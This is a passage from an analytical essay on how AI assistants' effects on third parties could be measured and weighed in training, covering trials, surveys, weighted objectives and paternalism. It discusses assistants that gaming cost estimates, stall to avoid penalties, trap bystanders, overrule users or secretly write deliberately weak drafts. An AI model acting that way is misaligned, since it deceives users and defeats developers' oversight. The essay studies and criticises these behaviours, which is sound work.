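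The estimates are larger for people who took part. Out of every 1,000 participants, 36 found a stable job within eight months because of the program. But there were about 2,300 nonparticipants in the same areas for every 1,000 participants, and the program left an estimated 48 of them without a job they would otherwise have had. Had Crépon and colleagues ignored this displacement, they would have credited the program with 57 jobs instead of 36, and with no job losses. Because the program cost €585 more per person than ordinary counseling, €100,000 would then have appeared to buy 9.7 jobs, but it buys none once the displaced workers are included.

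The net loss of 12 jobs is very uncertain, and Crépon and colleagues warn against taking it seriously. If there were no true effect, a spillover estimate as large as −2.1 points would occur by chance slightly less than one time in ten, and one as large as −1.3 more often. Men accounted for the losses, and the researchers found no solid explanation for the difference between men and women. In places with few jobs, they did find the pattern competition would predict. J-PAL, the economists' research network, reports in its summary that graduates without an offer in the most competitive markets were 7.7 points less likely to have a stable job than those in areas without the program.

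The trial also couldn't show that losses grew as more eligible graduates were offered counseling. These graduates made up only 19% of young jobseekers on average, so raising the share of them offered counseling in an area from 25% to 75% raised the share of all young jobseekers offered it by less than 10 points. Counseling may also have displaced older or less educated workers, but the researchers had no data on them. An AI assistant that most jobseekers can use would change the competition for jobs much more than this program did, which should make any displacement easier to detect.

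By 12 months, people who had been offered counseling were no more likely to have a stable job than anyone else. The program mostly helped some graduates find work a few months sooner while others found it a few months later. A study that followed only the participants for eight months would have missed the delay for other graduates and would not have shown that the gain was temporary.

### Asking the people affected

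Jobs are relatively easy to count. For most other effects, researchers need information from the third parties themselves, such as how long they spent reading something or what they gained from a deal.

For recipients, the most useful measure is time. A developer could take 40 closed complaints where the right decision is known and have its assistant write a long and a short version of each. Caseworkers paid to take part would get versions at random, never two of the same complaint, and record their time and decision. If the long versions take 50 minutes instead of 30 and the decisions are no better, the extra 20 minutes are imposed work. If the long versions lead to better decisions, some of the extra time was worthwhile. Office software could record the time automatically, but it would count a file left open over lunch as reading, and staff might reasonably object to being monitored.

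An experimenter can measure a seller's gain from a negotiation by privately asking for the lowest price they would accept and subtracting it from the sale price. The spillover effect is the average gain of sellers who face AI-assisted buyers minus that of sellers who face unassisted buyers. Failed talks have to count as zero gain, because leaving them out would hide part of the damage from hard bargaining. For example, if sellers who make a deal gain $25 on average but a fifth of the talks fail, the average gain is $20. Sellers may misstate their lowest price, although they have little reason to if the experimenter keeps it secret.

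Quarrels and personal messages have no price, so researchers would have to ask both the user and the friend she wrote to the same questions about a message, such as whether it was fair and whether the relationship is better or worse than before. The difficulty is reaching the friend. Suppose 200 users have written to someone with an assistant's help, and 50 of the recipients feel badly treated. If users pass on the contact details of 60% of the contented recipients but only 10% of the others, the survey reaches 90 contented people and five unhappy ones. Researchers would then estimate that 5% of recipients felt badly treated, when the true figure is 25%. Recruiting pairs of people before either of them writes anything would avoid this, but the participants would know they were being studied.

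### What people would pay for everyone to stop

Surveys that measure a product's value usually ask what someone would want in exchange for giving it up while everyone else keeps using it. The answer may be high because the product is good, or because it's unpleasant to be the only person without it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, separated these two reasons for social media by also asking people to value a situation in which everyone stops using it.

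The experimenters asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on deactivating their accounts for four weeks under three conditions, using a payment scheme that gave them no reason to exaggerate. The students knew that the mass deactivation would really happen if two thirds of the students at their university took part. The amounts for TikTok come from a policy brief by the same researchers, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026).

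| Who stops using TikTok | Average answer from TikTok users |
|---|---|
| Only the student | Would want $55 |
| The student, when other students are leaving too | Would want $39 |
| All participating students, as a single decision | Would pay $24 |

These answers fit the formulas for the town. A user values TikTok at $55 compared with being the only one without it, which is the usual comparison, and at −$24 compared with nobody having it, which is the direct effect. Being the only one without TikTok is therefore $79 worse than nobody on campus having it, so the spillover is −$79. "Nobody" is an approximation, since students who didn't take part would have kept their accounts.

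To check whether the students simply disliked technology companies or other people's phone habits, the researchers asked the same questions about map apps, which don't leave out people who lack them. According to Bursztyn and colleagues' 2023 draft, students put a large positive value on everyone having map apps. Some students may have doubted that the mass deactivation would go ahead, as they put the chance at about 45% on average for Instagram. Those who thought it more likely put an even more negative value on the platform.

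The method could work well for AI help in contests. Researchers could ask students in a course graded on a curve how much they would want to be paid to give up an assistant for a term while their classmates kept theirs, and then how much they would want, or pay, for the whole class to give it up. In the earlier two-person contest, where an assistant costs 10, each person would want 3.9 to give it up alone but would pay 10 for both to give it up. If students answered similarly, the assistant's popularity would be weak evidence that they were better off with it.

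A cheaper version only asks people what they would prefer. Bursztyn and colleagues asked Americans about luxury brands, and 44% of those who had bought them for themselves said they would prefer a world without any of those brands, as did 69% of those who owned none. Respondents have no money at stake in such questions, but for social media their answers agreed with the choices that involved real money. An office could ask its staff whether they would prefer that everyone, including themselves, wrote reports without AI.

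People's answers include only the effects they know about. For instance, a class that would happily keep AI assistants may not have considered the employers who rely on its grades, so researchers have to ask the employers separately.

### Listing effects before measuring them

A new treatment may save a hospital money by sending patients home early, while their families take time off work to look after them. To help show such effects, the Second Panel on Cost-Effectiveness in Health and Medicine, a group of US experts, recommended in 2016 that every cost-effectiveness study include an impact inventory. This is a table of possible consequences inside and outside the health system, including patients' and carers' time, transport, lost work, education, housing and crime. Researchers mark which consequences their analysis includes, so readers can see what it leaves out.

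An inventory for an assistant that drafts complaints about rental deposits might look like this:

| Who | Possible effect | Does a user-centered measure include it? | Where evidence could come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant | Time saved, deposit recovered | Yes | Ratings and later outcomes |
| Caseworker | More or less reading | No | Timed reading of sample letters |
| Letting agent | Time spent answering, money repaid | No | Survey of agents |
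| Other complainants | Longer or shorter wait | No | The ombudsman's published waiting times |
| The agent's other tenants | Agent stops keeping deposits unfairly | No | Repeat complaints about the same agent |

The last row is a benefit, which a team looking only for harm would probably forget. The inventory doesn't measure how large each effect is, and a developer could list an awkward effect, write "no data" beside it and carry on. Still, giving the caseworker her own row makes her harder to overlook.

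### Obstacles

Users can agree to take part in a trial, but other people affected by the help they get usually can't. Crépon and colleagues drew names from official unemployment registers, and graduates not chosen in the lottery could only decline the surveys afterwards. Some of them probably took longer to find a job because others had counseling. Arguably, a trial adds little risk of its own, since an ordinary launch does the same to users' rivals without anyone measuring it. But measuring third parties also means collecting information about them, which they can object to even if the assistant did them no harm.

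When individual consent is impractical, a group could decide. *From Clicks to Consensus*, a 2026 paper, proposes assemblies that would give or refuse consent to uses of data on behalf of a community. An assembly for a trial on deposit complaints could include tenants, agents and caseworkers. The paper notes that assemblies take time, can be manipulated, and may override an individual's choice. Allowing people to opt out would help with the last problem. The paper also suggests using an AI moderator to save time, but that would be awkward if the assembly were deciding on an AI company's own trial.

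Privacy also makes it hard to link an AI's help to its effects on third parties. To find out how a user's AI-drafted letter affected a caseworker, a developer would have to match a private conversation with an office's files. Confidentiality law prevented Crépon and colleagues from linking their trial to tax and social security records, so they relied on four rounds of surveys. Randomizing by region avoids some of this difficulty. If a developer made drafts shorter in a random half of the country's regions, it could compare public figures on complaints and waiting times between the two halves without identifying anyone.

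Some effects reach people through several steps. A longer letter takes longer to read, which lengthens the queue, which may mean that someone else loses her flat before the office opens her file. Researchers can measure each step separately and multiply the results, but the uncertainty compounds. If each of three steps could be half or double the best estimate, the result could be off by a factor of eight, or more typically by about three if the errors are unrelated.

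Effects that reach a whole market are the hardest to measure, because no town without AI assistants is left for comparison. Suppose 40% of jobseekers everywhere already use an assistant, and a trial raises this to 60% in some towns. In the town model, the chance of finding work for people without an assistant would fall from 25% to 23%, so the trial would measure a loss of 2 percentage points. Their full loss, compared with a time before AI assistants, would be 7 points.

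*Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (2024) models a more extreme case. People choose between a generative AI and an online forum that is useful only if enough others take part. As people leave for the AI, the forum empties. The AI gets worse when it goes a long time without training, but it is still better than an empty forum, so nobody goes back, and people can end up worse off than if the AI had never existed. If a company took the AI away from a few randomly chosen users, they would do worse, so the trial would still show that the AI was good for its users. The model doesn't show that this has happened anywhere, but it gives a reason to ask people to compare the present with a world in which nobody has the product, as Bursztyn and colleagues did.

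Cost is the most ordinary obstacle. Crépon and colleagues had government support, 235 areas and nearly 30,000 people selected for surveys, and still couldn't tell whether losses grew with saturation. Their lists were also out of date, since 45% of respondents said they already had some work at the time of the lottery. An AI company can randomize a feature for millions of users at almost no cost, but it would still have to pay to find out what happened to everyone else.

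### What a developer could run now

The table ranks the methods by how soon a developer could use them without new laws, government partners or strangers' private data.

| Rank | Method | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Impact inventory for each major use | A few days of staff time and advice from people on the receiving end | The size of each effect |
| 2 | Timed reading by paid recipients | Sample documents and a few dozen readers | Queues and changes in the number of documents |
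| 3 | Bargaining experiments that record both sides' gains | Paid participants with known values | Long relationships and real stakes |
| 4 | Survey on everyone stopping | About 1,000 people who know the product's effects on them | People who don't know they are affected |
| 5 | Saturation trial inside client companies | Dozens of clients willing to vary who gets a feature | Anyone outside those companies |
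| 6 | Matched surveys of users and the people they write to | Pairs recruited in advance | People who refuse to take part |
| 7 | Saturation trial across regions or a whole marketplace | A government or platform as partner, and years of data | Effects that had already spread before it began |

Timing how long people take to read an assistant's drafts is probably the most cost-effective method. The readers can consent, the developer controls what they read, and the results help the developer decide how long drafts should be, which it has to do anyway. This method would have shown how long the tenant's six pages took to read.

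Saturation trials inside companies are the most neglected of these options. A developer that sells its assistant to 60 businesses could give a new report-writing feature to no staff in 15 of them, a third of staff in another 15, two thirds in another 15, and all staff in the rest. Spillover would show up among staff without the feature, for instance in the hours they spend reading colleagues' reports. Because the writers and readers work for the same client, the client has a reason to want to know the total effect on both and can ask its staff to take part. Staff should still be able to decline without their manager finding out, since an employer's permission is not the same as an employee's consent.

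None of the top six would measure effects on rival jobseekers or on people waiting in a public queue. To measure those effects, a developer would need a partner with its own records, such as a jobs platform or an ombudsman, and would have to agree on the trial before releasing the feature to everyone.

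## How could third parties' interests enter an assistant's training?

A developer that has timed caseworkers reading its assistant's drafts knows how much work each draft causes, but this knowledge has no effect until the developer uses it to train the assistant.

### Aligned with whom?

Researchers call an AI system aligned if it pursues the goals people want it to pursue. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, point out that this leaves open which people. A system has direct alignment if its goals match those of its operator, meaning whoever creates, runs and controls it. It has social alignment if its goals match those of society, including the welfare of everyone it affects. In one of their examples, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep users on a social network, and it also makes them more politically polarized. If this dismays Mark, direct alignment has failed, because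 he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he doesn't care, the system is doing what he wanted, but social alignment has failed.

An assistant that writes six pages for a satisfied tenant has a social alignment problem, so understanding her wishes better won't fix it. The company behind the assistant has little reason to pay for a fix, since users pay it and caseworkers don't. Korinek and Balwit expect that social alignment may be an afterthought for developers, who may not even have enough reason to find out what harm their systems do. They also see some pressure from employees, customers and shareholders to address it.

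### A weight on other people's losses

The simplest change to the training objective is to add third parties with a weight:

score = dU + w × (sum of dT)

As before, dU and dT are the changes in the user's and each third party's welfare. The weight w is how much a third party's loss counts compared with the user's. A weight of 0 gives the ordinary objective, and a weight of 1 counts everyone equally.

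Suppose the assistant can write draft A, which gives the user +10 and costs others 8, or draft B, which gives the user +8 and costs others 1. Draft A scores 10 − 8w and draft B scores 8 − w, so B wins when

8 − w > 10 − 8w, or w > 2/7

which is about 0.29. The 2 is what the user gives up by taking B, and the 7 is what others are spared. Now add a draft C that concedes most of the user's case, giving the user +2 and others +1.

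| Weight | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 2 | A |
| 0.2 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 2.2 | A |
| 0.5 | 6 | 7.5 | 2.5 | B |
| 1 | 2 | 7 | 3 | B |
| 4 | −22 | 4 | 6 | C |

If the weight on others' interests is above 3, the assistant writes draft C. Compared with draft B, the user loses 6 and others gain 2, so she would probably stop using the assistant.

A small weight on third parties' interests is enough when the user has an alternative that is nearly as good. The tenant's one-page letter took her five minutes longer than the six-page one and saved the caseworker and the agent 140 minutes in total, so any weight above 1/28 would have produced the short letter. In the salary negotiation, trading some salary for Fridays at home instead of pushing for more money cost the worker $1,000 and left the employer $4,000 better off, so the weight would have to exceed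 1/4. The assistant would give up a pure transfer only at a weight above 1. A weight between 0 and 1 therefore discourages waste without stopping the assistant from bargaining for its user. But the worker would still lose $1,000 for her employer's benefit, and she might reasonably object to an assistant that made this choice without asking her.

*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) tested this kind of weight on simulated robots. Two robots on a grid each had to build a box, and both needed the only key to the factory. Each robot lost 1 point per step, and the second robot lost 100 if it never got the key. The first robot learned by reinforcement learning, trying actions and repeating those that earned more reward. Its reward was its own points plus the other robot's points multiplied by the weight.

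| Weight on the other robot | What the first robot does | First robot's points | Other robot's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Waits and lets the other go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

These results match the calculation for the drafts. The first robot loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the other 90, so a weight of 1/90 is enough. With a weight above 1, the first robot gives up 8 points so that the other can gain 8, which leaves the total unchanged. In another version, where the second robot arrived after the first had left, a heavy weight led the first to carry extra materials to the factory, although the second could have fetched them while losing no more points.

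The experimenters knew how many points each robot had. The first robot also had its own task, so nobody relied on it the way a user relies on an assistant. Alamdari and colleagues didn't try to find out what real people gain or lose, although they suggest doing so through observation, simulation or crowdsourcing.

### Where the missing numbers could come from

A developer could hire raters to compare answers from a third party's point of view, such as the caseworker's, and train a second reward model on their choices. It could then add that model's weighted score to the usual one, much as Meta's team combined hearts with helpfulness and safety.

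Comparisons record which letter people prefer but not by how much. In the standard model of such choices, the gap between two scores depends only on how often raters pick one over the other. If 90% of raters prefer the short letter, the gap is the natural logarithm of 90/10, about 2.2, whether the long letter wastes five minutes or five hours. To capture the size of the loss, raters would have to estimate it in minutes or money, or developers would have to time the raters. Raters would also need careful instructions about which losses count, because someone playing the letting agent will prefer the letter that doesn't ask for the deposit back.

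Raters with no stake in a quarrel can be consistent about who behaved badly. When Cheng and colleagues needed neutral judgments of people's quarrels, paid raters gave results similar to those from Reddit. But estimating how long a stranger will need to answer a letter is a different skill, and people who answer such letters as part of their work would probably be better at it.

Simulated recipients would be cheaper. A second language model could play the caseworker, read the draft, decide the complaint and report what it had to check. The nearest result concerns users themselves: in the shopping experiment described earlier, training on feedback given after a simulated outcome left far fewer shoppers with regrets. A developer could simulate outcomes for third parties in the same way, but the experiment did not test whether the benefit would carry over to them.

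Simulations can misjudge effects on third parties. The simulated car renters described earlier read far more fine print than real shoppers do, and a simulated caseworker that reads 200 pages without tiring would make long letters look harmless. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) proposed a simpler kind of simulation, in which a program estimates another's welfare by calculating the reward it would get in the other's place. This works only if both want some of the same things. An assistant that had learned from tenants to value long letters would estimate that caseworkers value them too.

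A third source is a model trained on existing records. An ombudsman's files could show how handling time varies with a complaint's length, number of grounds and number of citations, and a developer could use them to predict how many minutes a new draft would take to handle. But long complaints may take longer because the cases are harder, and the model would then penalize citations even where the caseworker needs them to decide the case. The developer could avoid this by training the model on how long readers take with long and short versions of the same complaint.

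Training can also reward an assistant for what other people are still able to do, rather than for their welfare. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) describes an extra reward that depends on which tasks from a list others could still start once the system has finished. If the tasks are all equally likely, this reward is proportional to the number that remain possible. In the paper's example of a robot cook in a shared kitchen, using up the milk would count against the robot if someone might want some later.

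This approach suits assistants that act, such as by booking rooms, better than assistants that write. A caseworker who receives a long letter can still do everything she could do before, only later. Someone also has to list the tasks, and simply counting them gives making tea the same weight as making dinner for ten.

### An assistant that blocked the hallway

Some researchers train assistants to increase the user's control over what happens next. Control is useful for almost any goal, so the assistant can help without guessing what the user wants. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, tested how this affects another person who is present.

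Their tests used small boards with walls and movable boxes. A simulated user and a simulated bystander each got a reward for reaching a goal, on some boards after touching a key. Both could occupy the goal at once, so one's success didn't prevent the other's. The user and the bystander learned to move around the board alongside an assistant that acted at random. Their behavior then stayed fixed while the assistant trained on one of four objectives:

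| Objective | What the assistant tries to increase |
|---|---|
| Empowerment | How strongly the user's actions determine where the user ends up |
| A simpler stand-in for empowerment | How widely the user's possible end points are spread |
| Discrete choice | How many different end points the user could reach in a set number of steps |
| Entropic choice | How unpredictable the end point is if the user moves at random |

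The assistant knew neither person's goal, so the calculations assumed that the user moved at random. None of the objectives included the bystander.

On all four example boards and with all four objectives, the user gained control and the bystander lost it. On one board, the assistant pushed a box into a hallway, which freed the user and shut the bystander in. Stepping aside without touching the box would have helped the user just as much. On another board, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four turns, and it did so more often as training went on, although its reward included nothing for harming anyone.

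Yang and colleagues then moved the key and the goals to make 110 versions of the hallway board. The empowerment objective reduced the bystander's control in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway. The bystander lost control even in versions where the two people had different goals.

Adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's mostly solved the problem. The bystander gained control in about half of the same 106 versions, and in the rest kept about as much control as with a randomly acting assistant. But the user collected significantly less reward than with the assistant that considered only the user. On the original hallway board, both people still did better than with the random assistant.

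The experiments on the weighted objective compared only weights of 0 and 1. Since the hallway board had an alternative that was just as good for the user, a much smaller weight might have spared the bystander with little loss to the user, which would be easy to test. Some of the user's loss may also come from measuring control instead of welfare, because an assistant that knows nobody's goals may spend effort opening routes that nobody wants to take.

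Yang and colleagues designed the boards so that the problem could arise, giving each a narrow passage and starting the user trapped in a corner. They doubt that the joint objective would work with many bystanders, since the assistant would have to know what each of them could do. Language assistants differ from these simulated ones because users usually tell them what they want, but a language assistant could still cause the same kind of harm. For example, an assistant that kept its user's options open for Friday night might book tables at five restaurants and cancel four at the last minute.

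### Counting impacts instead of votes

The weighted objective has one user and a list of third parties, but developers train an assistant on feedback from many people. Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, ask how to combine feedback from people who disagree. They propose looking at how a model's choices affect each person and choosing among those effects directly.

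Suppose a model chooses between a six-page letter and a one-page letter, and it picks the long one 90% of the time. That is 40 percentage points more often than a coin toss would, and the long letter has five extra pages, so the model's impact is 0.4 × 5, or two extra pages on average. A tenant who values each extra page at +1 gains 2, while a caseworker who values each at −4 loses 8. Real models affect many features besides length, so each person's welfare is the model's impact on each feature multiplied by how much that person cares about it, summed over all features.

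Welfare is then a simple sum, which makes limits easy to set, whereas its relation to a model's internal settings is complicated. If the caseworker may lose at most 4, the average can rise by only one page, so the model may write the long letter at most 70% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a limit of this kind has the same effect as giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it and leaving everyone else's weight unchanged. A developer who doesn't know what weight to choose could therefore choose the largest loss it is willing to cause, which would determine the weight. Too strict a limit has the same drawback as too large a weight. A rule that no draft may impose any loss on others would exclude both A and B and leave the user with draft C.

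They also show that, under their assumptions, standard training on everyone's pooled comparisons produces a model with the same effects as one that picks a rater at random for each question and follows that rater's choice. Suppose nine tenants each gain 1 from long letters and one caseworker loses 20. The model writes the long letter nine times in ten, although the caseworker's loss of 20 exceeds the tenants' total gain of 9. Welfare suffers most when many people have a mild preference and a few have a strong opposite one, which is usually the case for users and the people who must read what they send.

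The tests used people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, moral dilemmas like those raised by self-driving cars, and answers from language models. In the language model data, which covered 2,387 people, ordinary training left some people worse off than a model that chose at random would have. Setting a limit on harm protected them but somewhat lowered average welfare. The worst pattern didn't arise in any of the four datasets, but these included only people who had given their preferences, so a caseworker who never took part would be missing from this calculation too. The method also assumes that a model fitted to a person's choices can measure their welfare, and user ratings have the same weak point.

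### Who sets the weight, and whose losses count

Users could set the weight an assistant gives to third parties' interests with a slider. Considerate users might raise it, but those who cause the most trouble would leave it at zero. A company could instead set one weight for everybody, but it would then be influencing millions of negotiations and complaints without asking anyone. Korinek and Balwit warn that an altruist who acts on a mistaken idea of what society wants becomes a dictator, however good the intentions. No voting rule fully resolves disagreement, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

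One proposal is to use only the part of the ranking that people largely agree on. Nearly everyone would agree that a tenant should spend five more minutes to save two strangers 140 minutes. Far fewer would agree that a worker should give up $1,000 to save her employer $4,000. This is a good argument for giving third parties' interests a small weight, which would change only the first kind of choice, but a weak argument for a weight near 1.

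Governments could also give companies a reason to adopt the weight. Korinek and Balwit suggest taxing harmful activities that are too useful to ban and giving the revenue to the people harmed. If a company otherwise aimed at its users' benefit, a charge of 30 cents for each dollar of loss to third parties would give it the same reason to prefer draft B as a weight of 0.3. Someone would have to measure the loss, however. Korinek and Balwit also favor norms that apply directly to AI systems and not just to their operators. A regulator can test a lending program for bias more easily than it can test a loan officer, and could similarly test how a writing assistant chooses between long and short drafts.

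Whose losses count depends partly on the earlier distinction between transfers, wasted effort and wrongs. Korinek and Balwit observe that society lets a company take customers from a competitor, so an AI system that helps it do so can be socially aligned despite the rival's large loss. The number of people affected matters too. A letter to a newspaper that takes 100,000 readers a minute each uses nearly 1,700 hours of their time, but they chose to read it. An assistant that counted those hours as a loss would advise people against writing to newspapers.

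Giving different people different weights can also cause problems. In an example from Alamdari and colleagues, Alice loses 20 points whenever someone walks through her garden. A robot that gives Alice's losses a weight of 1 walks around the garden. With a weight of 10, the robot gives up 50 points to build a fence, and Bob, whose welfare counts as much as the robot's own, has to take a longer route.

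### Errors and gaming

An estimate of dT can be useful without being accurate. With a weight of 0.5, draft B scores higher as long as the developer estimates that it saves others more than 4 minutes. The true figure is 7, so the estimate could be two fifths too low and B would still score higher. For the tenant's letter, an estimate of 11 minutes would be enough, though the true saving is 140. Errors are most likely to change the choice when the drafts have similar scores, which is also when a wrong choice does the least harm.

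Training makes errors in these estimates worse, however, because it selects drafts that score well. Suppose the assistant considers ten drafts that would each cost others 8, and the estimates are typically off by 3 in either direction. The draft with the lowest estimated cost will seem to cost about 3.4. An assistant trained for long enough could learn to write in ways whose cost the estimate misses, such as sending six one-page emails instead of one six-page letter. It could also shift the work to someone whose time isn't counted, for example by advising the tenant to phone.

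A penalty at the end of a task gives a system a reason never to finish. Alamdari and colleagues noticed this in their own method and proved that it can't happen if the system is also penalized for every step and later rewards count as much as immediate ones. An assistant that isn't penalized for each step might keep asking the tenant questions instead of giving her a letter that would incur the final penalty.

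People also have reasons to game the score. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) studied a robot that serves several people, learns what each of them wants by watching what they do, and tries to maximize their total welfare. They applied a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Roughly, if a group has more than two possible outcomes and no single person decides, someone will sometimes gain by misrepresenting what they want. Say three people want a room at 18, 20 and 22 degrees and the robot sets it to the average, 20. If the third person pretends to want 28, the robot sets it to 22.

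A follow-up with the same main title, by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), showed that a computer can quickly work out how best to misrepresent someone's preferences to a common learning method. It also proposed a partial remedy, which is to learn from choices that have consequences for the person making them. Someone who has to sit in a 28-degree room to show a preference for heat has less reason to exaggerate it. In a vote with three people and three options, the share of possible preferences that gave someone a reason to vote dishonestly fell from a third to a ninth when voters also bore the direct consequences of their own choice.

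Unlike the people that robot served, a letting agent gives the tenant's assistant no instructions. But once third parties' losses affect training, third parties have a reason to overstate those losses. Letting agents who filled in a survey could report that every complaint takes them a day to handle, and assistants would learn to write weaker complaints. Timings of paid readers who have nothing to gain from the result would be harder to manipulate. Users could also cheat by telling the assistant that nobody else will read the letter.

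## Can an assistant protect third parties without becoming paternalistic?

An assistant that considers a caseworker's time will sometimes write its user a different letter from the one she had in mind, and she may ask why it gets to decide that. Only some of this behavior is paternalistic, though people often call it that.

### Whose good is the reason?

Paternalism means interfering with a person's choice against their will for that person's own good. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, whose essay *Paternalism* (1972) is a common starting point, later broke the idea into three conditions. One person treats another paternalistically by doing something, or failing to do it, when this

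1. interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy,
2. goes ahead without their consent, and
3. has no reason except the belief that it will be good for them.

Suppose the tenant asks for six pages and the assistant will write only one. If it refuses because she might regret sending a long letter, it meets all three conditions for paternalism. If it refuses to save the caseworker reading time, it fails the third and isn't paternalistic, although the tenant gets the same page. "That's my own business" is a good answer to a worry about her regrets, but it doesn't answer a worry about the caseworker.

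Consent can remove the paternalism too. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. A user asks ChatGPT to stop him ordering sweets on impulse, then later asks it to order a chocolate cake. ChatGPT should check once, then order the cake if he confirms. He agreed to this check in advance, and he still decides whether to order the cake.

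John Stuart Mill's harm principle, in *On Liberty*, makes a similar distinction. Society may use power over someone against his will only to prevent harm to other people. "His own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." Mill still thought a person's own good was a sound reason to argue or plead with him. So an assistant may tell the tenant that a long letter could weaken her case, as long as it writes the letter if she still wants it.

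Limiting help to protect someone else is therefore not paternalism, and the harm principle doesn't rule it out. But that alone doesn't justify it, because Mill thought that many losses to others, including those of disappointed competitors, gave no ground for interfering.

A definition based on reasons is hard to apply to a language model, which may not have a single reason for a reply. A developer can instead test what changes the reply, for example by requesting the same six pages twice, once as a letter to the ombudsman and once as the tenant's private notes. If the assistant insists on one page both times, protecting a caseworker doesn't explain the limit, because no caseworker would read the notes.

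### What users can still object to

In the salary negotiation, an assistant would be disloyal if it gave up $1,000 of the worker's gain to benefit her employer without asking the worker. A human agent who did the same would also be disloyal, no matter how much the two sides gained together.

People also dislike lectures. Adults already know that caseworkers are human beings, and most users who are reminded of it never meant to mistreat anyone. An assistant could instead say "The ombudsman's staff read every page," which is just as short and lets the user draw her own conclusion.

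The assistant usually hears only one account, so it should be slow to condemn either the absent person or the user. A tenant who sounds vindictive in a letter to her landlord may have a dreadful landlord. An assistant that weakens the letter because of her tone has decided the dispute without the evidence an ombudsman would ask for.

An assistant that tries to protect third parties can easily treat its users unequally. Suppose two tenants have the same complaint, and one mentions that she wants to make the rental agent suffer. The assistant penalizes her candor with a reminder and a milder letter, while the other tenant, who has learned to leave out such remarks, gets everything she asked for. Similarly, if one company's assistant held back in contests while other assistants didn't, that company would mostly be helping its competitors' customers.

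An assistant could go further than refusing and report the user, for example by warning the letting agent or telling a university which student asked for an essay. But it would sometimes report innocent people because it knows so little about each case, and those who most need to speak freely, such as someone frightened of a partner, might stop asking for advice.

### From a better draft to a refusal

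These objections carry more weight the more an assistant takes away from the user, which is a reason to use the mildest response that protects the third party. Here are five possible responses, in order, to a user who wants help with a 40-page complaint.

| Response | What the assistant does | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A version that serves both sides | Drafts three accurate pages with the dates in order | A few minutes choosing among her grounds |
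| A stated fact | Writes 40 pages and mentions that someone has to read them all before deciding | A few seconds |
| An alternative | Writes 40 pages and offers a three-page version as well | The time it takes to compare them |
| Declining one part | Writes the complaint without the citations it can't confirm | Citations that might not exist |
| Refusing | Writes nothing | All the help, unless she finds it elsewhere |

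The first response is the mildest only if the user didn't specify a length. If she asked for 40 pages and the assistant gives her three, it has overruled her, and it should tell her so and offer the rest.

An assistant could also write all 40 pages and make them deliberately unpersuasive. This is worse than refusing, because a user who is refused can spend ten minutes finding other help. Suppose she has an 80% chance of winning a $600 claim, and the weakened complaint cuts that chance to 50%. She loses $180 on average and never learns why. She may even rate the help highly, since the pages look impressive.

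Secretly sabotaging a user's draft harms more than that user. Once people know that an assistant sometimes does this, nobody can trust its drafts without checking them, including the many users it helped in good faith. It also harms the developer, because people complain about refusals but can't complain about sabotage they haven't noticed. If the assistant was wrong to suspect the user, nothing would reveal the mistake.

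A short default draft can look uncomfortably similar. In the earlier example with two drafts, the one that was better for everyone combined left the user 2 points worse off, and she might not notice. Such a default is acceptable because the developer has announced it and the user can get the other draft by asking.

It isn't clear how users would react to the milder responses. The model that Meta trained on users' heart reactions sometimes marked down correct refusals, and in the experiments on quarrels people rated critical replies lower than flattering ones. But the critical replies told people they were in the wrong, which is much harsher than a remark about reading time. When the same researchers tried neutral replies, people often took them for approval. So stating a fact might offend hardly anyone but also change very little.

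### Four requests

In a hard salary negotiation, most of what the employer loses goes to the worker, so an assistant that held back would be disloyal to her for no good reason. It can still look for trades, such as Fridays at home, and ask whether she would take one in place of more money. It should refuse to lie, for example by inventing a rival offer. Clubic describes a similar case in OpenAI's rules. A user wants a $150 airline fee canceled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. ChatGPT may not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay.

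An assistant might refuse to write a student's coursework essay because she would learn more by doing it herself, which is paternalistic. It might also refuse because the essay would push a classmate out of the top grades and mislead employers, which isn't. The strength of the second reason depends largely on the course's rules. If they allow AI, her classmates can use it too, and the university has accepted that its grades will be a weaker measure of unaided writing. If they forbid it, she would be breaking an agreement that other students keep.

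When a student asks an assistant to write her essay, the assistant usually doesn't know the course's rules, so it can ask. If she says the course allows this, the assistant should help, and if she is lying, the university can find out more easily than the assistant can. If she says the course doesn't allow it, the assistant can decline to write the essay and still explain the subject or critique a draft she wrote herself.

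The 40-page complaint is an easier case, because a short, accurate version normally serves both the user and the caseworker. But a complaint about six years of hospital treatment may need every page, and the assistant can then put a one-page summary in front of the records. If the user hears all this and still wants 40 pages of argument, the assistant should probably write them, leaving out citations it can't confirm. The caseworker's extra hour is a real loss, but the ombudsman can set a page limit for everyone, and the user could get the 40 pages from another assistant in a minute.

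Suppose a woman asks an assistant to help her tell mutual friends that her former partner was controlling. He isn't there to answer, and the assistant can't tell from her request whether this is true. Refusing would protect him if she is lying, but it would leave her without help if she is telling the truth. Developers know about the danger to him. For example, an earlier edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed damaging falsehoods about a person, amplified by social media, among the risks of AI.

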